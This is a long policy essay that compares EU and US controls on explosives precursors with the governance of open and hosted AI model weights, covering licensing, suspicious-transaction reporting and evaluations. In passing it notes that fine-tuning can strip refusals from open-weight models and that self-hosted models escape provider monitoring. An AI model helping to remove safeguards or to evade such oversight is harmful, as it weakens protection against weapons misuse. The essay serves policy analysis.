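# What controls on explosive and chemical precursors teach about governing general-purpose model weights

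## What precursors and model weights are, and why they are compared

A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that someone can also turn into an explosive, a drug or a poison. Farmers, patients and factories need precursors, and bomb makers and drug makers can often buy them in the same shops. Governments have spent decades looking for rules that prevent misuse without burdening legitimate users, with mixed results.

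Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, and others publish them for anyone to download. Most people want a capable model for harmless work, but a few may want help with a weapon, and the developer usually cannot tell them apart in advance. Since at least 2018, writers on AI policy have looked to controlled chemicals and other dangerous goods for ideas.

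### Why governments control the chemical when the instructions are public

Goods and knowledge that can be used to help or to harm are called "dual-use", and they include common household products. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser, but it was also used in the truck bomb that wrecked a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Hydrogen peroxide is both a disinfectant and an explosives precursor. Many cold tablets contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine.

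The US National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, found that people can buy explosives precursors legally in hardware, drug and garden shops because the chemicals have so many legitimate uses, and that bomb-making instructions are readily available too. A government has little hope of recalling a text once people have copied it, but fertiliser has to travel from a factory to a shop to a buyer, and an official or a clerk can intervene along the way. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that much of the export-control regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans such weapons, likewise limits access to chemicals and their precursors more than to information on toxicity or manufacture.

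Assessments of AI already use this reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) rates the risk that AI will widen access to nuclear and radiological weapons as lower than the chemical and biological risk, mainly because the materials are so hard to get. Anderljung and Hazell discuss a 2021 case in which two researchers used a drug-discovery program to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules, which could harm people only if someone made them. Anderljung and Hazell favour some limits on access to such programs, but think that measures outside AI, such as order screening by firms that synthesise chemicals for customers, probably matter more.

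### Recording sales, checking buyers, changing the product

Precursor laws differ greatly in detail, but most of their requirements are of three kinds: recording the sale, checking or limiting the buyer, and changing the product.

Sale registration requires the seller to record who bought a product, when and how much. Registration alone does not prevent anyone from buying, but investigators can use the records later, and having to leave a name may deter some buyers. Its usefulness depends largely on whether anyone can compare records from different shops.

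A point-of-sale control applies when a product is sold. It may be an identity check, a licence requirement, a quantity cap or, at its strictest, a ban on sales to the general public. Some laws also require sellers to file a suspicious transaction report, a notice to the authorities that a purchase or enquiry looks wrong. Such reporting depends on how well shop assistants and wholesalers know what customers normally buy.

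A formulation change makes a product harder to misuse while preserving its ordinary use. Clerks and customers don't have to do anything new, and the protection still works if the product is stolen. The chemistry can be difficult because the property farmers pay for may also be the one a bomb maker wants.

All three families appear in a study that Congress ordered after the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. According to the National Academies, the study committee recommended in 1998 choosing among awareness, record keeping, licensing, adulteration and banning, depending on how serious the threat appeared. Adulteration is an older name for a formulation change. Awareness means teaching sellers and others what to look out for, since their reports are of little use otherwise. The committee also wanted further analysis of costs, with the affected industries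 taking part, before any control took effect.

### Model weights, hosted and published

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The model's weights determine what that output is, and training sets their values using many examples. This account comes from *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

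A hosted model stays on the provider's servers. Users send text over the internet and get text back, but never receive the weights. The provider can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. It can also offer verified access, releasing a model or a sensitive capability only to users whose identity or purpose someone has checked.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. This takes far less money and skill than training a new model. Fine-tuning can add abilities, such as a better command of a minority language, and it can remove a model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests. Developers who publish weights cannot see how people use them, and cannot take them back, because users can pass on copies.

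Some researchers are therefore working on built-in safeguards, which are limits trained into the weights and meant to survive download and alteration. Ordinary refusals do not survive alteration. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on the sharing site Hugging Face with their guardrails deliberately removed.

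Developers have options between hosting a model and fully publishing its weights. They can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Even hosting does not guarantee safety, since, as Just Security points out, a foreign adversary may get what it wants from a public chat window without possessing the weights.

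US export policy has treated the two kinds of model very differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that put certain closed weights under export control, and, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes, exempted weights that developers had already made public. (The Trump administration said that May that it would rescind the rule.)

NTIA found that open weights let less wealthy groups take part in AI research, reduce a few large developers' control of the market, and allow a hospital or a bank to use a model without sending its data to another company. These users are in roughly the same position as farmers in the fertiliser debate.

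People mostly fear that models will be misused to help with weapons and hacking. A 2023 US executive order, whose definition NTIA adopted, singled out models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that could enable offensive cyber operations, or that could evade human control. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* describes a further concern specific to open weights. A group that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't need to connect to a company's data centre, so nobody at the company could notice the misuse.

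How much danger open weights add is a separate question. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter compares what a would-be weapon maker could learn from an open model with what closed models and search engines already offer. Based on the evidence available in July 2024, NTIA concluded that it could neither justify restrictions on open weights nor rule them out for the future. That judgement is now dated, because *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones within a few months. It proposes making each release depend on demonstrated safety.

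The debate over open weights continued in 2026. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, reports that more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, denied wanting a ban and called for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. According to the essay, the disagreement is about when the risks justify restricting a release, and whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly entrench the largest laboratories.

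### Who has compared AI with controlled chemicals

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) makes an early comparison, listing chemicals useful for explosives among the dual-use cases that AI policy could learn from. It offers research questions on the subject but no findings. It also warns that AI resembles cryptography, since both are immaterial, run on general-purpose hardware and have a very wide range of legitimate uses. Governments had run into difficulties when they tried to put cryptography under export control, and the paper suggests that AI policy should perhaps avoid that approach altogether.

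Most later writers used nuclear weapons as their precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models dominate, especially in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. But the nuclear precedent fits published weights badly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on the nuclear case, acknowledges that nuclear proliferation has no obvious counterpart to the release of model weights.

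When work on AI governance does draw on chemical controls, it often applies them to computer chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens the control of AI chips to export controls on fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents, and treats weights as secrets to guard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as one model for a system that could halt large training runs. The convention's member states declare relevant facilities and precursors every year and accept inspections, and the paper proposes similar declarations for data centres. It also proposes quotas for chips, modelled on the yearly production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances according to expected legitimate need. Unlike weights, chips are manufactured objects with serial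 numbers, so this work does little to resolve how weights should be governed.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a short case study in an appendix to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), which considers what to do about people who modify a model that someone else has built. The case study covers the European Union's rules on explosives precursors, under which suppliers check a buyer's purpose and documents and report suspicious transactions. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests that AI providers might likewise vet or license customers who want to modify a model significantly, and report suspicious activity. It also takes the idea of traceability from food law, so that a regulator could trace a modified model back to its original after an incident. The precursor case study describes what the rules require, but does not examine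 whether they have stopped anyone or which features of the chemical trade made them workable.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends combining screening by suppliers of materials with AI access that depends on verified users and purposes. The paper thus treats precursor control as a complement to model control rather than a template for it.

The comparison has also reached public debate. Lanzos, in *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, cites export controls on chemical and biological precursors as a reason to license access to powerful weights. Opponents compare models to other products. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argued that a model's maker, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, cannot ensure that nobody ever uses the product to do harm, and urged governments to regulate high-risk applications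 instead.

There seems to be no full study of what precursor laws achieved and whether the same measures would work for model weights. Precursor agencies have also received little attention as precedents for AI regulation. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) scored US federal agencies on qualities such as expertise, enforcement against large companies and use of risk assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency and several financial regulators ranked near the top. The Drug Enforcement Administration, which polices drug precursors, is not on the list of leading agencies.

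### Five conditions for a precursor control

A rule that works for fertiliser depends on facts about fertiliser and the people who sell it. Five of these facts matter most, and each suggests a question to ask about any product that a government wants to control in the same way.

1. Does use consume the material? Fertiliser on a field is gone, and so is fertiliser in a bomb. Anyone who wants to make a second device needs a second supply, which gives the authorities another chance to notice and gives a quantity cap its meaning.

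2. Does it pass through sellers whom the state can identify? Somebody has to keep the record, check the licence or refuse the sale. A shop or a wholesaler has an address and something to lose. Theft and private resale weaken the condition, which is why the National Academies looked for weak points along the whole supply chain and not only at the till.

3. Does misuse look different from ordinary buying? A clerk can report only what seems odd. In 2011 a Norwegian extremist obtained ammonium nitrate on the pretence of farming and killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo. To a supplier he looked like a customer.

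4. Are the substitutes poor? Substitution is the switch by offenders to another chemical, supplier, country or method after a control takes effect. The National Academies call it displacement, and warn that bombers who lose one precursor may turn to another, to commercial explosives, or to a different kind of attack. Drug makers have a further option in the designer precursor, a close chemical relative of a controlled substance that a manufacturer produces to fall outside the legal list.

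5. Can ordinary users bear the cost? Each check takes time or money from people who have done nothing wrong, and a reformulated product may do its proper job less well.

How well a seller can tell misuse apart largely determines what ordinary users have to pay. Anderljung and Hazell write this "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" as a product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

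The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of ordinary use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm a control prevents divided by the share of that value it destroys. Each share depends on how often the control affects that kind of use and how much difference it makes when it does. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the control prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

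Invented figures show how demanding this is. Suppose one sale in a million goes to a bomb maker, and that such a sale does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary sale does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1. A check that blocks half of the bomb makers but also turns away 5 per cent of honest customers has a Targetedness Ratio of 10, so the harm it prevents only equals the good it blocks. If it turns away 1 per cent of honest customers instead, it prevents five times as much harm as the good it blocks. When misuse is this rare, the error rate among honest customers matters as much as the share of bomb makers the check stops.

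## The European Union's rules on explosives precursors

The European Union (EU) has controlled the sale of explosives precursors since 2014. For the first six years, member states could ban sales to the public, license buyers or just record who they were, so different governments tried different controls on the same chemicals. The EU then removed the option of only recording buyers, largely because attackers had been willing to give their names.

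### Ban, license or register

Few European governments regulated explosives precursors before the EU did. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which argued for replacing the first EU law, counts three member states that had legislation specifically on these chemicals and six that had voluntary schemes or other softer measures.

In 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed one licensing system for the whole Union. The European Parliament and the national governments agreed on looser rules in Regulation 98/2013, which applied from September 2014. The regulation put precursors on two lists, restricted and reportable. Members of the public could not buy, possess or use the seven restricted substances, which included hydrogen peroxide, nitromethane and nitric acid, above a set strength, but weaker products remained on sale. The reportable substances, such as acetone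 and several fertilisers, generally remained on open sale, though a separate EU chemicals law already limited the ammonium nitrate that the public could buy. Sellers had to report purchases they found suspicious of chemicals on either list.

A government that did not want a complete ban could use licensing or registration instead. Under licensing, an authority decided in advance whether a person could have the chemical. Registration let anyone buy it if the shop recorded the sale, but the law allowed this for only three substances, up to a second, higher limit. By February 2018, twelve member states had banned all the restricted substances, eight required licences for all of them, and another eight banned some and required licences or registration for others. Only six countries used registration.

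The restrictions covered only private individuals. Any company could still buy the chemicals, whether or not it needed them for its work, and the law did not define a professional user.

### The 2018 evaluation

The European Commission evaluated the regulation less than four years after it began to apply. It drew on a study by the consultants Ernst & Young and the research institute RAND Europe, interviews, a public consultation with 83 responses, and member states' assessments of their own systems. The evidence was limited. A survey sent to 273 businesses drew 24 replies, few of them from retailers, who had to do most of the checking. Six of the replies came from European trade associations, so the survey represented more businesses than the count suggests. Information about the chemicals used in particular attacks was often classified, and few countries had accurate statistics on licences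 or reports. The Commission therefore looked mainly for signs that the law had contributed to security and did not try to measure by how much.

The best-supported finding is that the chemicals became harder to buy in shops. Twelve national authorities, 70 per cent of those that sent assessments, said availability to the public had noticeably fallen. Some manufacturers and retailers dropped restricted products even in countries without a ban. One member state that had faced many attempts at misuse reported a third fewer police cases involving precursors each year. Industry continued much as before, and the value of production rose for every restricted substance except nitromethane. The Commission suspected that a cancer warning explained that exception.

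Private users seem to have lost little. People across the EU applied for fewer than 1,000 licences and received fewer than 500, mostly for hydrogen peroxide and nitromethane. They wanted the chemicals to clean swimming pools, bleach hunting trophies or fuel model cars and aircraft. Authorities often refused because a weaker product would do the job, and one country turned down 99 per cent of its hydrogen peroxide applications for that reason. In another country, hunters switched to a weaker bleach. But the low number of applications may not mean that need was low, since officials also noticed more people trying to buy online and from countries with laxer rules.

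Some authorities approved licence applications unless they had a reason to refuse, while others refused by default, and the share granted ranged from 1 to 86 per cent. The same hobbyist could count as a legitimate user in one country but not in another.

For businesses, the Commission estimated the cost of training staff at €4.6 million to €29.9 million a year and the cost of reporting at €96 million to €368 million, with a best estimate of €232 million. But most of the firms interviewed said they had faced no major new costs. These findings can both be true because a firm might spend about one working day a month on reporting, and a very large number of firms sell these chemicals. Nobody knew the exact number, so the consultants estimated it from general business statistics, which helps to explain the wide range.

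One national authority put the cost of a single recent attack with homemade explosives at more than €100 million. If that figure is typical, reporting would have to prevent a little over two such attacks a year for the money saved to cover its cost.

Attackers were still obtaining the chemicals. Between November 2015 and May 2017, attacks involving homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Ansbach and Manchester killed at least 195 people and injured more than 1,000, although many of the victims in Paris died by gunfire. In some cases that police investigated, the attackers had obtained regulated precursors legally, or at least without stealing them. Some had falsely claimed to be professional users. In one attack, the perpetrators used only products that the restrictions did not cover.

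Market research in one member state also found that a significant number of retailers did not know that they sold explosives precursors. The chemicals are in so many household goods that officials could identify only some of the sellers and struggled to reach every business in the supply chain. Far fewer businesses handle drug precursors, which the EU controls under separate rules.

Online sales were even harder to supervise. In the public consultation, 24 per cent of respondents said a physical shop had asked them to show a professional purpose, compared with 15 per cent for online purchases. The study found almost no restricted products at the large online retailers it examined, but national authorities reported that such products were easy to find elsewhere online.

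### Why registration disappeared

Officials and businesses described registration as the least cost-effective of the three systems, because shops had to record every sale and inspectors had to check the records. In most of the countries that used it, no authority reviewed the entries systematically. One country carried out more than 250 checks and found breaches in over a quarter of them.

The more serious problem was that some attackers did not mind giving their names. According to the European Commission, investigators had often found after attacks that the terrorists were registered under their real identities at several shops. A person who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear a later investigation. The registers could still have alerted police if officers had seen the entries promptly and compared them across shops, but police usually received them too late.

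Investigators check the registers after an attack, so this evidence covers only the people whom registration failed to stop. It leaves out anyone who abandoned a purchase rather than leave a name, and nobody can say how many people did. The evidence is fairly convincing that registration does not stop a determined suicide attacker, but it is much weaker on whether registration deters people who hope to avoid being caught.

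The EU's 2019 law ended registration as an alternative to a ban or a licence. It still requires sellers to keep records of the restricted sales it allows, both to licensed individuals and to businesses, but the buyer must be checked before the sale.

### A hobbyist and a pool company under the current rules

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) has applied since February 2021. It keeps the two lists, now with nine substances on each, and moved sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate from the reportable list to the restricted one. Member states may license private use of only four restricted substances, so private buyers cannot get permission for the other five anywhere in the Union. Four of those five are chlorates and perchlorates, for which hardly anyone had sought licences under the old law.

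EU member states differ on whether a hobbyist may buy model aircraft fuel containing more nitromethane than the public limit allows. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a ban in 16 member states and some form of licensing in eight. For Austria, Germany and Spain, it names the national law without describing the system. In France and Poland, which have bans, a shop may not sell the fuel to the hobbyist, and the hobbyist may not bring it in from abroad or keep it at home.

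In Sweden, which licenses four substances, the hobbyist can apply for a licence. The authority considers whether the need is genuine, whether a weaker fuel or another substance would work, how the applicant plans to store the chemical, and the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. Other member states have ten working days to answer a request for information about convictions. The authority must refuse a licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the stated purpose. A licence lasts at most three years and may cover one purchase or several.

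The hobbyist then takes the licence and proof of identity to the shop. The seller checks both at every purchase, writes the amount sold on the licence and keeps the details for 18 months. An online seller must make the same checks, for example by having someone inspect the licence on delivery. If a significant amount goes missing, the hobbyist must report the loss within 24 hours of noticing it.

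A company that maintains swimming pools can buy strong hydrogen peroxide without a licence or advance review by any authority. The seller asks for proof of identity from the person acting for the company, the company's name, address, line of business and tax or registration number, and a statement of what it will use the chemical for. The seller then judges whether that use fits the business. A pool company has an obvious use for hydrogen peroxide, but an order from a translation agency should prompt questions. The seller need not repeat a successful check for a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. The seller must also keep these records for 18 months.

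The business rules respond to the 2018 evaluation, which had found buyers posing as professionals. The law now defines a professional user as someone with a demonstrable need for the chemical in their trade, and a company buying for other purposes counts as a member of the public. An official with access to criminal records still examines hobbyists, but a company has to satisfy only the seller, who cannot see those records and earns money from the sale. The structure of the law suggests that the EU accepted this difference because requiring a licence for every farm, laboratory and cleaning firm would have put a far larger burden on ordinary trade. The consultation supports this inference, since both businesses and authorities had objected to heavier controls along the supply chain as disproportionate.

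Online marketplaces, which bring buyers and sellers together without owning the goods, have lighter duties. A marketplace must tell its sellers what the law requires and help them comply, for instance by offering a tool for checking licences, but it does not have to check the customer's identity or licence itself. It must also have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and report those it finds. It has no general duty to monitor everything on the site, and if its procedures are suitable, it is not liable under the regulation for a transaction they miss.

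The Commission can add a chemical to the reportable list, or change the concentration at which a restriction begins, without a full new law, and in an emergency the change takes effect at once. Adding a chemical to the restricted list still requires ordinary legislation, which the Commission said usually takes more than a year, but a member state may restrict the chemical on its territory in the meantime. The rules need some way to adapt like this if offenders switch chemicals, as several of the officials interviewed in 2018 expected.

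### What a suspicious transaction report can do

Sellers and marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction, or an attempted one, within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Each country runs a contact point that takes reports day and night. The European Union's warning signs include a customer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use, wants an amount or combination unusual for legitimate purposes, will not show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale but does not have to. The reporting duty covers chemicals on both lists at any strength, except in complex mixtures from which recovering the chemical would be extremely difficult.

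Reports of suspicious purchases have sometimes helped police stop attacks. In 2015 someone at a shop in Germany found a purchase of precursors odd and told the police, who went on to foil a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The buyer had reportedly used a false name, so a register alone would have recorded the wrong person. The European Commission refers to several plots that reports helped to stop, but describes only this one.

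The evaluation gives no EU-wide total for how often sellers report. One country of five million people had recorded close to 150 reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances since the first regulation took effect, most of them from the police and other authorities rather than sellers. Figures from other countries differed greatly. If the whole EU had reported at that country's rate, the Commission's estimate of business costs would work out to tens of thousands of euros per report. Both the reporting rate and the cost estimate are weak, so this result indicates only the rough scale.

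Even a careful seller will report mostly innocent people, because so few customers are bomb makers. In a made-up example, ten of the one million sales in a year are malicious. Sellers flag 90 per cent of the malicious sales and only 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones, which is better than anyone could expect from busy shop staff.

| | Sales | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 |
| Innocent | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
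| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 |

Share of flags that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 of every 100 flags therefore fall on innocent customers, and one malicious sale still goes unflagged. Flagging that sale too would barely raise the share of correct flags, to 10 out of 1,010. Flagging fewer innocent customers would raise it much more. If sellers flagged only 0.01 per cent of them, about 9 of 109 flags would be correct, or roughly 8 per cent.

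Reporting is still useful when few flags are real, because a report only prompts the police to check a sale. A flag raises the chance that a given sale was malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. If a first check takes an hour, one officer could get through all 1,009 reports in about six months, which is little effort for a chance of finding nine bomb plots.

A report can also add to what the police already know, even if neither would justify much action by itself. Suppose the police know that the buyer has been in contact with a known extremist, and that such contact is 100 times as common among bomb makers as among innocent customers whom sellers have flagged. The odds that the purchase is malicious then rise from 9:1,000 to 900:1,000, a probability of nearly one half.

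An hour spent checking a report costs the police little, but the Commission's figures suggest that training staff and watching for odd purchases across thousands of shops is expensive. Innocent customers who are reported also lose some privacy, because the seller passes their names to the authorities. Reports are also useful only if someone acts on them.

Before the EU rules existed, Norway's Police Security Service received a tip about the man who bombed Oslo in July 2011, but it had not followed up by the day of the attack. Norway's official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, reported in 2012 that customs officers had given the service his name months before the bombing. He had bought some of his materials online. He had bought chemicals from a supplier in Poland, and his name was on a list that customs drew up under Global Shield, an international project for tracking explosives precursors.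 The inquiry concluded that the service could have learned of him earlier with better working methods, but it found no grounds for saying that the service could and should have prevented the attack.

That second conclusion is easy to overlook. A follow-up might have found only the farmer he was pretending to be. But it was the step at which someone could have connected the purchase with other information about him, and nobody took it. Most names on such a list belong to harmless customers, as expected from the calculation, and a busy office can easily set the list aside.

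The EU's first regulation, from 2013, also bound Norway through the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's market law to three neighbouring countries. Norway later went further than the regulation required by extending its ban to companies with no professional need for the chemicals and making sellers register their sales to professional users. The European Free Trade Association's *Factsheet* on the 2019 regulation lists that law as still under scrutiny for inclusion in the European Economic Area's rules.

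### Whether the rules have prevented attacks

In the 2018 evaluation, the European Commission called the first regulation a key factor in preventing terrorist attacks in Europe. It also reported that both the number of attacks involving precursors and the number of deaths from attacks with explosives had risen significantly since 2013. Neither statement shows whether the law worked, because without it attacks might have risen even faster or just as much.

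Bomb attacks are rare, which makes it hard to tell whether the rules prevent them. If a country would normally average two attacks a year and a law prevents half of them, it still has about a 26 per cent chance of two or more in a year, assuming attacks occur independently. Without the law, it has about a 41 per cent chance of one or none. A single year's count is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect, and over a longer period other things that affect the number of attacks also change.

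Those other changes can be large. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), its agenda for countering terrorism, reports 57 terrorist incidents in the EU in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The figures cover attacks of every kind, including those with knives and vehicles. The total fell by about half from 2023 to 2024, although the same precursor regulation was in force in both years. An analyst could judge the new regulation a serious failure by comparing only 2019 and 2023, or a great success by comparing only 2023 and 2024.

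Comparing countries does not solve the problem either. Governments that fear an attack may choose stricter controls, so a strict country can have more plots for reasons unrelated to its rules. Buyers can also cross a border or order from abroad, so one country's lax rules can affect another country's figures. Police and customs were also changing their methods in the same years. Some of the evidence is secret, and a would-be bomber who gave up after failing to get a chemical usually leaves no trace.

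Opinion surveys cannot show whether the controls prevented attacks. In the 2018 consultation, 68 per cent of those answering said that the controls protected the public to a "moderate" or "high" extent, but the Commission's summary also reports that 52 per cent chose "low" or "moderate". Both figures include the respondents who chose "moderate". Most respondents were businesses and associations, which could say whether a product had been withdrawn from sale but had no particular knowledge of prevented attacks.

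Better administrative data should now exist, because since 2022 the European Union has required member states to send the Commission yearly figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, licence applications and inspections. Governments must separate online from offline activity for most of these. The figures could show whether sellers report more often, whether inspectors visit them and whether licensing authorities still differ as much as they did in 2018. They would be more useful if they included what police did with each report, but the regulation does not require this.

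The same law set 2 February 2026 as the deadline for a new evaluation. The Commission consulted the public between March and June 2025, and combined the evaluation with an impact assessment of possible changes. According to the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the consultation asked about the regulation's costs and effectiveness, and about the threat from alternative precursors and how to control them. In November 2025 the Commission said the work was still in progress. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, it said access to the means of carrying out attacks needed further restriction, and named drones, 3D-printed weapons, knives and vehicles as methods terrorists had turned to.

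## Explosives precursors in the United States, and two 2025 attacks that involved chatbots

The European Union controls who may buy explosives precursors, while the United States has mostly controlled the places that store them in bulk. Private buyers in France cannot lawfully get strong hydrogen peroxide. Americans can generally order it without showing identification, but until 2023 American plants with large stocks of it had to satisfy federal inspectors.

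The bombings of the 1990s help to explain this choice. The truck bombs in New York and Oklahoma City needed a lot of material, and the National Academies noted in 2018 that much of US policy since then had concentrated on attacks of that kind. Large sites are also much easier to supervise than shops. Only six American plants made ammonium nitrate at the time, but thousands of dealers and farmers handled it. A chemical company that could lose its permits also has more reason to be careful than a shop that sells the product as a sideline.

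### The facility rules and their lapse

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. A site that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to send the department details of its stocks. If the department judged the site high-risk, the owners had to write a security plan and admit inspectors. They could choose their own security measures as long as these met the department's standards. The department could fine a site that did not comply, or order it to stop operating.

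By the time of the National Academies study, about 38,000 facilities had submitted information, and 2,570 were regulated as high-risk. Around 3,000 sites had given up the listed chemicals or cut their holdings below the limits. Some buyers of hydrogen peroxide had switched to a slightly weaker product to avoid regulation. Smaller stocks leave less for a thief to take, but a site just under the limit needed no security plan. The study committee considered this a weakness because the limits were meant to stop vehicle bombs, and a bomb that one person can carry needs far less material.

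Congress had only ever authorised the programme for limited periods. It had already granted four extensions, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports. The bill's Senate sponsors were still seeking a deal with Paul's office on the last day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. They failed, and the programme's legal authority expired. The roughly 100 inspectors turned to a voluntary advice scheme.

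Four months later, *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) listed the work that had stopped. Kelly Murray ran chemical security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS in charge of the programme. Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month and finding security gaps on more than a third of them. CISA had also been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist, to help sites decide whom to let near dangerous chemicals.

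Murray argued that the agency would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist in those four months, but the figures support this only weakly. The checks had identified "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since they began in late 2015. If there were ten, spread evenly over that time, the chance of finding at least one in any four months would be a little over a third. It would be higher if the agency was checking more names towards the end. The inspection figures are stronger evidence of a loss, since they show that regular visits found faults that owners then had to fix.

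The programme has not resumed. In January 2025 the White House budget office approved the withdrawal of a planned revision of the rules, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025). GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, finds that high-risk sites now manage their own security and cannot check staff against the watchlist, which private companies have no access to search. Agency officials and companies called the loss of these checks the most serious consequence of the lapse. In May 2026 CISA was still exploring whether it could offer such checks under its remaining powers. Its chemical-sector staff had fallen from 214 to 52, so passing a bill would not be enough to restore the old programme.

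### The unfinished ammonium nitrate register

Congress did try to control the sale of one chemical, ammonium nitrate. In 1998 a committee had found no dependable way to neutralise ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which left the option of controlling who bought it. In December 2007 Congress told DHS to register sellers and buyers and check their names against the terrorist watchlist. Sellers would keep a record of each sale.

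DHS published a proposed rule in 2011 but never a final one, and no single decision ended the effort. The rule would have affected thousands of farm dealers and their customers, and a 2018 National Academies study that DHS had commissioned said it had been contested for almost a decade. The study weakened the case for the rule by concluding that controls on one chemical could not reduce the threat enough.

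The rule is still on the government's regulatory agenda. In August 2024 the agenda, available through govinfo, listed it at the "proposed rule" stage. In September 2025 the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) moved it to "Long-Term Actions", a heading for rules on which an agency expects to take no formal step within a year. The register has still not been built, nineteen years after Congress passed the law.

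By 2018, fifteen states had their own controls on ammonium nitrate, according to the National Academies. Most required sellers to record sales, and eleven required sellers to hold a licence, but buyers did not need one. After New York introduced its rules, fewer outlets there stocked the chemical. But each of the fifteen states bordered a state without such controls, so a determined buyer could drive to a shop that kept no record.

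### What the National Academies recommended

The 13-member study committee considered the whole range of precursors and began by ranking them. It gave equal weight to three criteria: whether a chemical suited vehicle bombs, bombs carried by a person, or both; whether bombers had used it before; and whether it could serve as a main ingredient without other specific chemicals. Of the 28 chemicals on the resulting list, ten met all three criteria (Group A), ten met two (Group B) and eight met one (Group C).

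The committee made one exception for a liquid fertiliser, which it put in Group A because bombers in Iraq had used similar solutions, although the commercial product had no history of misuse. The National Academies warned that a chemical in a lower group could become a priority at any time, and recommended strategies that covered several chemicals at once. In Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA had been able to change its methods in response to controls on individual chemicals and go on causing as much damage as before.

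The committee then traced how the Group A chemicals moved from factory or port to final user, and identified which laws and voluntary schemes applied at each step. Oversight was strictest at the start and decreased towards the customer. Federal law did not require shops to ask for identification or a reason for the purchase. Buyers could get every Group A chemical online, where sellers never meet the customer and can't easily see what the same person has bought elsewhere. Some large websites prohibited such sales, but independent sellers on those sites did not always comply.

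Even the industry did not understand parts of the trade. No ammonium nitrate producer sold the chemical to makers of exploding-target kits, yet kits containing it were on sale, and the committee could not find out how the kit makers obtained it.

These kits are sold to target shooters. The National Academies found that neither of two federal agencies regulated their sale. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives did not because the packaged components did not legally count as explosives. DHS could regulate security at a site that stored enough of them, but not the sales. Five states required a licence or permit to buy or possess the kits, and ten others allowed the purchase but required a licence to mix the components. The bomber who attacked New York and New Jersey in 2016 used such kits. The committee recommended that governments and companies make these rules consistent,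 and suggested that Congress could extend the powers of either federal agency.

The committee compared three options for ordinary shops and websites: a ban on private purchases, a licence and a register. All three included the same training, reporting and inspections, and left customers free to buy if they could prove they were businesses. The table shows some of the National Academies rankings, with 1 as the best.

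| | Ban | Licence | Register |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeping chemicals from attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tracking and connecting purchases | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of running the system | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cost of law enforcement | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sales and uses lost | 3 | 2 | 1 |

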